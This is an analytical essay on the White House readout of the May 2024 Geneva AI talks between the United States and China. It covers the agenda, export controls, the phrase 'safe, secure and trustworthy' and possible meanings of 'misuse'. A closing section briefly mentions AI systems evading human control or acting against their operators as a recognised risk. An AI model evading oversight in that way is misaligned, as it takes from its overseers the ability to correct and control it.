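# The US Readout of the May 2024 Geneva AI Talks with China

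## What did the White House say after the Geneva talks?

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). They met behind closed doors and issued no joint statement, but each government published its own account the next day. The American account was the seven-sentence *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). NSC stands for the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates US foreign and security policy, and PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. Watson listed the two delegations, called the discussion "candid and constructive", set out American views on safe and trustworthy AI, and said the United States had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC".

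### What a readout is

A readout is a government's own summary of a closed diplomatic meeting, which it publishes without agreeing the wording with the other side. Current and former officials told the Associated Press, for *Conflicting White House accounts of first Trump-Zelensky call as unclassified transcript released* (2019), that White House staff often write readouts of presidential phone calls beforehand, using official policy and the president's talking points, and are supposed to correct them afterwards. Staff work in a hurry because the National Security Council likes to publish its version before the other country does. Officials who had served under George W. Bush and Barack Obama said they left out sensitive details but never added anything that had not happened. The readout of Donald Trump's first call with Volodymyr Zelensky broke that rule. It reported that Trump had promised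 to help Ukraine "root out corruption", but the word "corruption" does not appear in the rough transcript.

The Geneva talks were probably easier to report accurately than Trump's calls. Trump was known for ignoring his talking points, and the people who drafted his readouts had often not listened to the call. In Geneva, an NSC official and a State Department colleague led the delegation together, and the NSC's own spokesperson, Watson, put out the statement. It seems reasonable to take what she reported as broadly accurate, but the caution about omissions still applies in full.

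Governments summarise the same meeting differently because they write for different readers. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken’s meetings in Beijing* (2023) lists several audiences for a Chinese press release: citizens who want to see their leaders stand firm, officials looking for a sign that they may deal with Americans again, and Washington and the rest of the world. China-US Focus' *Tale of Two Readouts* (2024) compares the two governments' accounts of a phone call between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in April 2024, a month before Geneva. It found that AI risks appeared near the top of the American readout but only in passing in the Chinese one, and that the Chinese text had Biden endorsing the one-China policy, which the American text did not mention. The two governments also use different names for the presidents' previous meeting, which American officials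 call "Woodside" and Chinese officials call "San Francisco".

The same pattern appears with other pairs of countries and other presidents. RFE/RL's *Were We On The Same Call* recounts that after Biden's first call with Vladimir Putin in January 2021, the White House listed four American grievances that the Kremlin left out. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Semafor reported that Beijing's account included a stark warning over Taiwan and Washington's didn't mention it. Accounts can differ like this without anyone lying. A readout is good evidence of what a government wanted on the record, but weaker evidence of how the conversation went.

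### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks go back to Biden and Xi's summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of "advanced AI systems", the US term for the most capable models, and to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. The Washington Times (2023) reported Biden saying after the meeting that the two countries would arrange for AI experts to discuss risk and safety.

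Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) said only that they "discussed next steps" towards a dialogue on AI in the spring. *China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation in anti-drug, AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, went further, reporting that the two sides had agreed to hold the first meeting of an "intergovernmental dialogue mechanism" that spring. A May report by NY1, a New York news channel, supports the Chinese account of the timing, saying that the two men had settled on the spring when they met in Bangkok. The word "mechanism" is more doubtful, because it implies a series of meetings and the White House did not use it in January or in May.

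Secretary of State Antony Blinken made the plan public in Beijing on 26 April. The State Department (2024) listed talks on AI risks and safety among the Woodside commitments he and Wang had discussed. Blinken then told reporters that the two sides had agreed to hold the first talks "in the coming weeks" and would share their views on the risks of advanced AI and how best to manage them, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*.

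Both governments announced the meeting on 13 May but described its agenda slightly differently. The White House expected the two sides to discuss how each understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gave a longer agenda: the technological risks of AI, its global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The last item could cover almost anything, including American restrictions on technology.

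### The text of 15 May

The readout opens with the delegations. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which also included officials from the Department of Commerce. For the Chinese side the White House listed five ministries and agencies and one office of the Communist Party:

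- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

The Chinese delegation was broader than the press had expected. On the day of the talks, Han (2024) had mentioned only the foreign ministry and the planning commission in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. Watson named both American leaders but no Chinese officials. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, lists the same six Chinese bodies and identifies Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as chairing the meeting with Chhabra and Center. Neither government listed its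 defence ministry.

Watson then recalled the Woodside summit and called the Geneva discussion "candid and constructive". According to Ng's guide to diplomatic language in *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump*, a "candid" exchange generally means that both sides stated their views, disagreed, and would not budge. Ng was explaining Chinese usage, but American usage looks similar, if looser. The White House had used the same words for the Woodside summit, where the presidents disagreed about Taiwan and human rights but still agreed to resume military contacts. The word is therefore a reliable sign of some disagreement but a poor guide to its extent.

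"Constructive" is harder to check. The Chinese government used the word too, calling the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), but both governments had a reason to call a first meeting constructive whatever had happened in it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, called the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. Hass did not say how he knew this, and American officials had told reporters before the meeting that the two sides had held several conversations about the agenda. But the mismatched announcements of 13 May fit his description.

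In the same sentence, Watson wrote that the United States and the PRC "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". This is the readout's only report of something both delegations did in the room. The word "respective" means that each side explained its own approach. Watson did not write that they had compared the approaches, found common ground or planned any joint work.

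"The United States" alone is the subject of each of the four remaining sentences. In the first, it "reiterated" the importance of using AI's benefits for sustainable development in both developing and developed countries. The talks were about risk, but this sentence was meant for poorer countries, whose approval Washington and Beijing were competing for. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes how Blinken and other officials sought that approval by promoting AI as a help towards the UN's development goals. The next sentence makes those benefits depend on AI systems being "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the Biden administration's standard phrase for its AI policy goal, and refers to building global consensus "on that basis".

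The next line, on the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", is the only openly critical one. "Including" implies that China was not the only culprit. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who else was behind it.

In the last sentence, the United States affirmed that the two governments need "open lines of communication" about the risks and safety of AI, which Watson presented as part of "responsibly managing competition". She attributed this view only to the United States, whereas earlier White House readouts had attributed similar statements to both sides. In the Woodside readout, both leaders stressed open lines of communication and the responsible management of competition, and in the Bangkok readout, "the two sides committed" to keep their channel open. China may have said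 something similar in Geneva, but Watson did not claim that it had. A plausible reason is that Beijing dislikes describing the relationship as a competition. Brookings noted of the 2023 meetings that Xi had told Blinken that competition "does not represent the trend of the times".

### Three versions of what the presidents agreed

Much of the readout closely follows the announcement of 13 May. The American delegation is the same, and "will exchange views" on risks has become "exchanged perspectives" on risk management. This fits the practice of drafting readouts in advance but does not prove that this one was. The lines on development, misuse and competition are new, as is the description of what Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside. The White House had by then described that agreement in three different ways.

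| White House text | What the presidents did | Aim | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit readout, 15 November 2023 | "affirmed the need" | Dealing with the risks of advanced AI; improving AI safety | Talks between the two governments |
| Announcement, 13 May 2024 | "noted the need" | The same | None mentioned |
| Geneva readout, 15 May 2024 | "affirmed the need" | Dealing with the risks of advanced AI | Convening "U.S. and PRC government experts" |

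The announcement is the weakest of the three, because noting a need is weaker than affirming it and its sentence no longer mentions talks. The readout returns to "affirmed", but the presidents now affirm the need to convene experts, which is close to what Biden told reporters in November, and the aim of improving AI safety is gone. The change may just be loose drafting, but it lowers the standard for success. One day of talks could do little to improve AI safety, but the Geneva meeting had, on its face, already brought government experts together.

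### What is not in the readout

The readout contains no agreement. Officials had told reporters beforehand to expect neither deliverables nor a joint statement. The readout also contains no date for a second round or promise of one. The closest it comes is a sentence on open lines of communication, which commits only the United States. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, thought the real test of the talks would be whether they continued.

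The readout does not mention nuclear weapons either. Earlier that month, a State Department official had urged China to match a 2022 American commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Han that the subject was politically unappealing to China's leaders, and that he did not expect the talks to go far into military uses of AI. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the omission probably reflects the agenda, though the readout cannot show whether anyone mentioned the subject in passing.

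The White House did not mention advanced chips, whose export to China Washington had restricted since October 2022. The Chinese readout makes it clear that the American restrictions came up in Geneva, as it includes a protest against restrictions in the field of AI. China-US Focus adds that the Chinese delegation tried to get limits on technology transfer reversed and proposed joint research projects instead. Watson mentioned none of this and attributed no statement to the Chinese side beyond its part in the exchange of perspectives. Readouts often leave out chips. Rush Doshi, who prepared Biden's calls with Xi, told Froman in *Trump, Xi, and the Making of a Presidential Phone Call* that neither government had mentioned AI chips after a 2025 call between Trump and Xi, despite the attention the subject was getting.

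## Why did Washington call the talks an exchange of views and rule out bargaining?

The Biden administration thought the United States and China should discuss the dangers of AI, but it was not willing to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises. It therefore limited the talks to risk communication, in which each government explains how it sees and handles a danger without bargaining over commitments. American officials called this "an exchange of views".

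### The terms of the talks

Senior officials described the terms to reporters, on condition of anonymity, in a call on Friday 10 May, four days before the meeting. One of them said the goals were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*. The talks would not aim at deliverables such as a pledge or a joint statement. Han reported that the two sides would discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety". The Americans also planned to describe their own measures. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) lists these as voluntary commitments from leading companies and mandatory safety tests.

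The officials then said that the talks would not promote technical collaboration, including joint research on the most advanced AI, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". "Technology protection policies" is the American term for measures that keep sensitive technology from China, chiefly the export controls on chips. One official added that it was still "worth opening a channel for communication on these issues". Han's paraphrase suggests that "these issues" included the protection policies, though the official may have meant AI risks in general.

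If Han is right, Washington was prepared to explain the controls and hear complaints about them, but not to change them in exchange for something else. Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later described a similar policy, though he did not mention Geneva. In September 2025 he told Schneider, in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the administration had decided internally which technology measures it needed, while "maintaining a diplomatic channel" to explain them to Beijing. It aimed to take every step it wanted and limit Chinese retaliation.

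The officials said very little about nuclear weapons. According to Martina and Hunnicutt's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, when a reporter asked whether the United States would give the subject priority, one official answered that they "wouldn't prejudge any specifics". Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that an official also declined to say how likely the two sides were to pledge to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet earlier that month, Washington had publicly urged China to make such a pledge.

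A later account by Jake Sullivan may explain the silence. Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, and Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that their statement had taken more than a year to negotiate. If so, that negotiation was already under way when the officials spoke to reporters, and they had good reason not to mention it. The administration would then have ruled out bargaining in Geneva, but not in every conversation with China about AI.

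Allies gave Washington another reason not to bargain. The officials said they had consulted allies and would bring China a "unified message", NY1 reported. Chhabra told Schneider that the American advantage in chips depends on Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments worry about lost sales and Chinese coercion. Washington would have found it hard to ask them to accept those risks while offering Beijing relief from the same controls.

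### Why talk at all?

One official said that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict, and that this was "particularly true in the case of AI". Sullivan's article gives a possible reason. As armies use AI to make decisions faster, an AI-powered system could start or escalate a conflict that neither government wanted.

A US official also cited precedent, saying the United States had "a long history of engaging with competitors" on global safety and security. Radio Free Asia took this as a reference to the Cold War effort to prevent nuclear war with the Soviet Union. That precedent supports talking to a rival but not refusing to bargain, because Washington and Moscow also bargained. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalls that in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis,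 the two governments signed an agreement on a hotline and a treaty limiting nuclear tests. McGuire points out in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has no comparable experience of a near-catastrophe to make it take such agreements seriously.

Sullivan's own view of the parallel better supports starting with communication. Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, or easily tell everything an algorithm can do. The same AI model can help with scientific research and with weapons, and in the United States competing private companies build the models. These differences make a verifiable bargain harder to design than an arms control treaty. Sullivan concluded that governments would need new methods and should start talking soon, not that they should avoid agreements.

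Finally, the officials reasoned that a channel could be useful without agreement on values. A second official said the two governments did not "see eye to eye" on many AI topics but that communication about critical risks "can make the world safer". The same official described a competition to shape the rules for AI, but also hoped that some rules could be "embraced by all countries". Han quoted this official as saying that American credibility with much of the world "will be enhanced if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety. The United States could gain that credibility by attending, largely regardless of what the Chinese said in Geneva.

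This approach to the talks fitted into a wider China policy that the administration called "invest, align and compete". Blinken introduced the policy at George Washington University in May 2022, in *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022). *Secretary of State Blinken spells out the Biden administration's approach to China* (Kelemen, 2022) explains the three words as investing at home, aligning with allies and partners, and competing with China. The policy started from the view that the United States could not rely on China to change course by itself, according to *Blinken on U.S. China Policy*, a summary by the US government broadcaster VOA.

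Chip controls belong mainly to the "compete" part of that strategy, and diplomacy was meant to make the competition less dangerous. An official on the call made the order of priorities fairly clear, saying that the approach "remains focused on" the strategy's three parts, "but we also believe" in intense diplomacy, as quoted in AllSides' *US and China to hold first talks to reduce risk of AI 'miscalculation'* (2024). Trading chips for safety commitments would have weakened the strategy that the diplomacy was supposed to support.

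### What Beijing raised

China's readout, posted on the WeChat account of the foreign ministry department that deals with North America, was somewhat warmer in tone than Watson's. China left out the word "candid" and claimed more common ground. In Geopolitechs' translation, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, and reaffirmed that they would carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Watson had reported neither point. Geopolitechs still judged the result "very limited consensus".

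China's tone was warm except on American technology policy, where it "expressed a stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The official English version, which CGTN carried, uses the harsher phrase "restrictions and repression". Beijing therefore raised the subject that Washington had declared non-negotiable. The Chinese delegation also proposed joint research, according to China-US Focus, though American officials had ruled that out too.

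None of this should have surprised the Americans. Han cited an April note by the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, which predicted that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI together. The agenda also left room for it, since China had announced a discussion of "other issues of respective concern" and the American officials had promised a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". But the Chinese government claimed only to have stated its position. It reported no negotiation over the controls and no American concession, so the limit set on the press call seems to have held.

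The two governments also disagreed about who should lead in setting global AI rules. China wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States. China-US Focus says China wanted to keep American companies and the American government from having decisive influence, and to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. American officials put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, but they also worked through the UN. Two months before Geneva, the United States had led a General Assembly resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored.

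### Did the approach work?

Most later assessments of the results are negative. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the talks "produced nothing because there was no leverage". These criticisms are slightly unfair, since the organisers had said they were not seeking deliverables. But they had also said the talks would lay groundwork for future rounds, and the meeting did badly by that standard too. The two governments held no official AI dialogue for the next two years, as Xiao (2026) observed in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*.

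It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the lack of bargaining. RSIS warned a week after the talks that a second Trump administration might suspend them. But Biden held no second round in his remaining eight months in office either, even though his ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, said in June 2024 that the United States wanted to continue. Fick suggested that the two governments could exchange information about how they align advanced AI with human values, and said the channel would help them "find areas to collaborate". His remarks were warmer than anything the officials had said before the meeting.

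Some assessments were more favorable. RSIS thought the talks set a useful precedent. The Chinese state newspaper's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), by Xu and Yang, reported that experts saw a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other. Sullivan conceded that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but he wrote that holding them was an important step and that both sides identified "critical areas of risk" for further work. Neither readout names any of these areas. Sullivan was in a position to know, but he was also defending his own policy.

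Washington excluded the subject China most wanted to discuss, US export controls. McGuire notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development. Tong Zhao told Han that Beijing's main motives were to gain insight into American thinking and a reputation as a responsible power. Beijing could still hope for both without discussing the controls, so it had reason to attend the meeting but not to concede anything.

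Even so, several of the meeting's critics would keep the controls out of the talks. Singer says the United States rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again. McGuire objects that Washington would give China the means to catch up and then have to hope that China kept its side of the bargain, which nobody could verify. This is a strong argument against trading chips for safety measures, since China would keep the computing power even if it later dropped the measures. It is a weaker argument against discussing the controls at all.

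The critics disagree more about what talks without bargaining can achieve. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts to meet regularly and share ways of testing models and reducing risks. Each country would then adopt what it found useful, whatever precautions the other took. McGuire accepts a narrow dialogue but doubts it will change Beijing's priorities while China believes it can catch up, so he would combine it with much tighter controls. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, put even less weight on meetings. In the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024), she said success should depend on whether the United States and its allies innovate faster and set the standards.

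In July 2026, former American officials made a more modest defence, arguing that dialogue serves US security even if the two sides only talk. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On the day of the Geneva talks, the Associated Press had already reported that American technology experts hoped for a glimpse of Beijing's thinking. The Chinese wanted a glimpse of Washington's too, and how much either side learns depends on whom the other sends.

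### Who came, and what they discussed

Several American writers blame the poor results on a mismatch between the delegations. McGuire writes that the United States sent "leading technical experts" to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer gives much the same account, and MacCarthy and Schonander add that the discussion turned to politics and trade as a result. Rush Doshi, another former Biden official, said Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

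Doshi's version is too simple. Both governments said China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Those officials may have been generalists, or the technical people among them may have said little, but neither readout describes anyone's expertise. The delegation leaders also differed less than Doshi implies. Yang Tao, who chaired for China, was a diplomat, but Chhabra was a lawyer and former speechwriter, as Schneider mentioned in their interview.

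The mismatch was probably more about purpose than about which ministries attended. China sent a senior diplomat to deliver a grievance, while the Americans wanted a technical conversation. Beijing may since have come to agree with the Americans, as Quartz (2026) reported that China was seeking technical rather than political engagement in the next talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the Geneva meeting "focused on AI military applications", but Watson's statement does not mention military applications. They made the same claim two months earlier in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), where they linked the meeting to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019. There is some support for a military element. Nextgov expected the delegates to discuss AI's role in military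 and national security settings, and the officials on the press call planned to complain about China's military use of AI.

But "focused" is too strong. Neither government listed its defence ministry or named military AI as a topic, and McGuire and Singer both describe an American agenda of extreme or shared risks. MacCarthy and Schonander may have attributed the subject of the unofficial dialogue to the official one. Military AI was probably one of the American complaints raised in Geneva, much as chips were the main Chinese one.

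## What did the United States mean by trustworthy AI and by misuse?

Watson didn't explain either of the readout's main terms. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" had a documented history, and China had already endorsed it at the United Nations. The meaning of "misuse" can only be inferred from some remarks officials made before the meeting and the US government's earlier complaints about Chinese AI.

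### Where the phrase came from

The White House was already using the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in July 2023, when several American AI companies made voluntary promises about their most powerful models. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes safety, security, and trust separately. Safety meant testing products before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and publishing the results. Security meant protecting models from hackers and disloyal employees, and sharing ways to prevent misuse. Trust meant letting people know when AI had made a picture or recording, avoiding discrimination, and protecting privacy and children.

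On 30 October 2023, about two weeks before the Woodside summit, Biden issued an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order treats "safe and secure" as a single goal, which required testing AI systems before use, monitoring them afterwards, and dealing with dangers in areas such as biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government how they were training and protecting them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour. Until officials set a permanent threshold, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

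Biden did not define "trustworthy" in the order, but he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help write guidelines for trustworthy systems within 270 days. He wrote that Americans could trust AI to advance civil rights only after technical evaluations, careful oversight and "rigorous regulation". He also promised to promote AI safety and security principles "with other nations, including our competitors", and the Geneva talks were an obvious place to do that.

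Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This removed the phrase's main basis in American policy eight months after the Geneva talks. Another White House order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

### Words China had already accepted

The phrase also appears in the title of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the work on the resolution, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the wording of the resolution's title to Biden's order.

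The American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support for the resolution since December, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). China is not among the 55 sponsors listed in the draft of 11 March, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that it signed up "at the last minute". DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported that the United States had 123 co-sponsors, including China, by the time of adoption.

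Watson's sentences on development and consensus closely follow the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024).

| Subject | Geneva readout | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "harnessing the benefits of AI for sustainable development" | Using AI to speed progress towards the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals |
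| Who benefits | "developing and developed countries alike" | "developed and developing countries alike" |
| Condition | AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to bring these benefits | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI can bring these benefits |
| Diplomacy | "continuing to build global consensus on that basis" | "the urgency of achieving global consensus" on such AI |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. In these two sentences, Watson was largely repeating a text that China had co-sponsored eight weeks earlier, which explains why she wrote "reiterated" and "continuing". She still attributed both positions to the United States alone. Perhaps the Chinese delegation didn't repeat the language in Geneva, or perhaps the White House wanted credit for it.

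China had accepted the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the General Assembly resolution, but not the requirements of Biden's order. The resolution described such AI systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, respectful of human rights and privacy, and directed towards sustainable development. Unlike the order, it set no computing threshold and no duty to report test results, and General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding. The resolution also limited its definition to AI "in the non-military domain", which made agreement easier but meant that the United States could not cite it when complaining about China's military use of AI.

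The two governments also regulate AI at home to prevent different dangers. Biden wanted companies to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, quoted in the American Society of International Law note, ban content "inciting subversion of state power" or "damaging the national image". A chatbot that refuses to criticise the Communist Party complies with those rules, but few Americans would call it trustworthy.

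After the talks, Liu Pengyu, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, used different terms, telling IT Brew that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable" (*The US, China, and the great AI race*, 2024). "Controllable" can mean that people can control an AI system, but Martina and Hunnicutt reported that Chinese authorities also wanted the country to develop its own "controllable" AI, which sounds more like independence from foreign suppliers.

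The two governments supported each other's texts even as they competed over wording. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution urging rich countries to close the AI gap with poorer ones, and the United States supported it, according to Fortune (2024).

### What officials said about China's uses of AI

US officials came closest to explaining "misuse" on the 10 May press call. A senior official said China was "rapidly deploying capabilities across civilian as well as military national security sectors". The official added, as quoted by NY1, that in many cases China did so in ways Washington believed undermined "both U.S. and allied national security". According to Radio Free Asia, the official then said the United States had "taken targeted actions to address those risks" and would "reiterate our concerns about Beijing's use of AI" in Geneva.

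The "targeted actions" presumably included the chip controls. If they did, the readout's sentence about misuse and China's complaint about American restrictions are part of the same dispute. Nextgov reported that Washington had revised its export rules several times in 18 months because it feared China would adapt the chips' technology for military purposes. The Diplomat also treated American worries about misuse as part of the justification for the controls. Watson's readout did not mention chips, but it included a large part of the American case for restricting them.

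The word "use" in the press call became "misuse" in the readout. In Biden's executive order, "misuse" mostly refers to dangers such as someone using AI to help develop a biological weapon, while the passage on rival governments refers to the "potential use of AI systems by adversaries". "Misuse" is a stronger word because it implies that China had broken some standard, though Watson did not name one.

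### What "misuse" could have covered

Neither government described the complaint in its readout, so any account of what the Americans raised is an inference. At least four subjects are plausible.

The most formal public record of misuse concerned surveillance and repression. In October 2019, the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The department cited repression, mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, as quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). The 28 included police bodies and eight companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms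 SenseTime, Yitu and Megvii, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

Journalists covering Geneva also connected misuse with surveillance. The Independent's *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others* follows the misuse charge directly with a description of China's camera networks and its tracking of citizens through chat apps. Washington could have cited the Assembly's March resolution as a standard, since it called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But the official on the press call spoke of harm to American and allied security, and repression inside China does not obviously fit that description.

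Military use fits it much better, and the delegation had planned to raise it. But there was little public evidence, as the officials quoted from the call did not cite a particular weapon or incident. The Diplomat suggested that the United States was worried partly because outsiders knew so little about China's military AI, and partly because China had said nothing about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

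The United States could hardly have objected to military AI itself. Biden's order called for guidance on the "continued adoption" of AI by the Defense Department, and the United States was seeking support for a non-binding declaration on responsible military use, which 54 countries had backed by the autumn of 2024. So a complaint about Chinese "misuse" would have had to be about how China's armed forces used AI, or against whom.

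The *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) had already raised influence operations, meaning covert attempts to sway foreign opinion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, publishes the report every year. According to MeriTalk's summary, it said China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence activity and "may attempt to influence the U.S. elections in 2024 at some level". Both claims are cautious, and the first describes experiments rather than a campaign. Still, if Watson was referring to influence operations, that would explain the word "including" in her sentence. The assessment warned that Russia and Iran might also use generative AI to interfere, according to ExecutiveGov, so they are obvious candidates for the culprits she left unnamed.

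The case that misuse included cyber operations was weaker in May 2024 than it is now. The same assessment called China the biggest cyber threat to American government, infrastructure and private networks, but it was referring to hacking in general. American concern about AI in hacking was mostly about the future. In his order, Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

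Later evidence has made that concern look reasonable. In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model in a hacking campaign. The campaign took place long after Geneva, so it cannot show what the Americans complained about there. The intelligence agencies' 2025 assessment helps even less, at least as summarised in Reuters' *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025). It again ranked China as the top military and cyber threat and reported its ambition to become the leading AI power by 2030, which is not a form of misuse.

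The complaint was probably mainly about military and security uses, since the official came close to saying so in advance. Influence operations are the next most likely subject. The Americans may well have raised several of the four subjects, because the official had mentioned civilian as well as military uses.

### How China responded

Chinese officials seem not to have answered the charge directly that week. In a statement to IT Brew, Liu called for the two countries to "engage in candid dialogue, manage differences", but did not address misuse. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 16 May, the day after the readout, nobody asked about it and Wang did not bring it up (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2024*, 2024). He accused Washington of "false accusations" and a "typical double standard", but he was talking about Chinese exports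 to Russia.

On the day of the talks, Wang dismissed related British claims about Chinese spies and cyberattacks as "groundless", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2024* (2024). Beijing could also point to its laws against manipulative AI fakes, which the United States lacked, as Keaten and Chan noted. This is only a partial defence, because the American lawmakers who raised deepfakes were worried about disinformation aimed at other countries, and a ban on fakes inside China does little to prevent that.

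China, in turn, complained about American technology restrictions. Each government could therefore present itself as responsible and the other as the source of the trouble.

### Misuse and accident

In misuse, an AI system does harm because its operator wants it to. In an accident the system fails, and in a loss of control it acts against its operator's wishes. American policy covered all three. Biden's order defined a class of dangerous models with examples that included helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and the "evasion of human control or oversight". The General Assembly likewise listed "accidents" next to "threats from malicious actors".

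The difference matters in diplomacy. Beijing has its own reasons to prevent a Chinese AI system from escaping its operators' control, since that would endanger China as well as everyone else. China and the United States had already both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI in November 2023. The two governments can also agree about some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten them both. Misuse by a government is much harder to discuss, because Beijing may regard what Washington calls misuse as policing or national defence. In 2026 Xi could himself speak of preventing misuse without conceding anything about China's own conduct.

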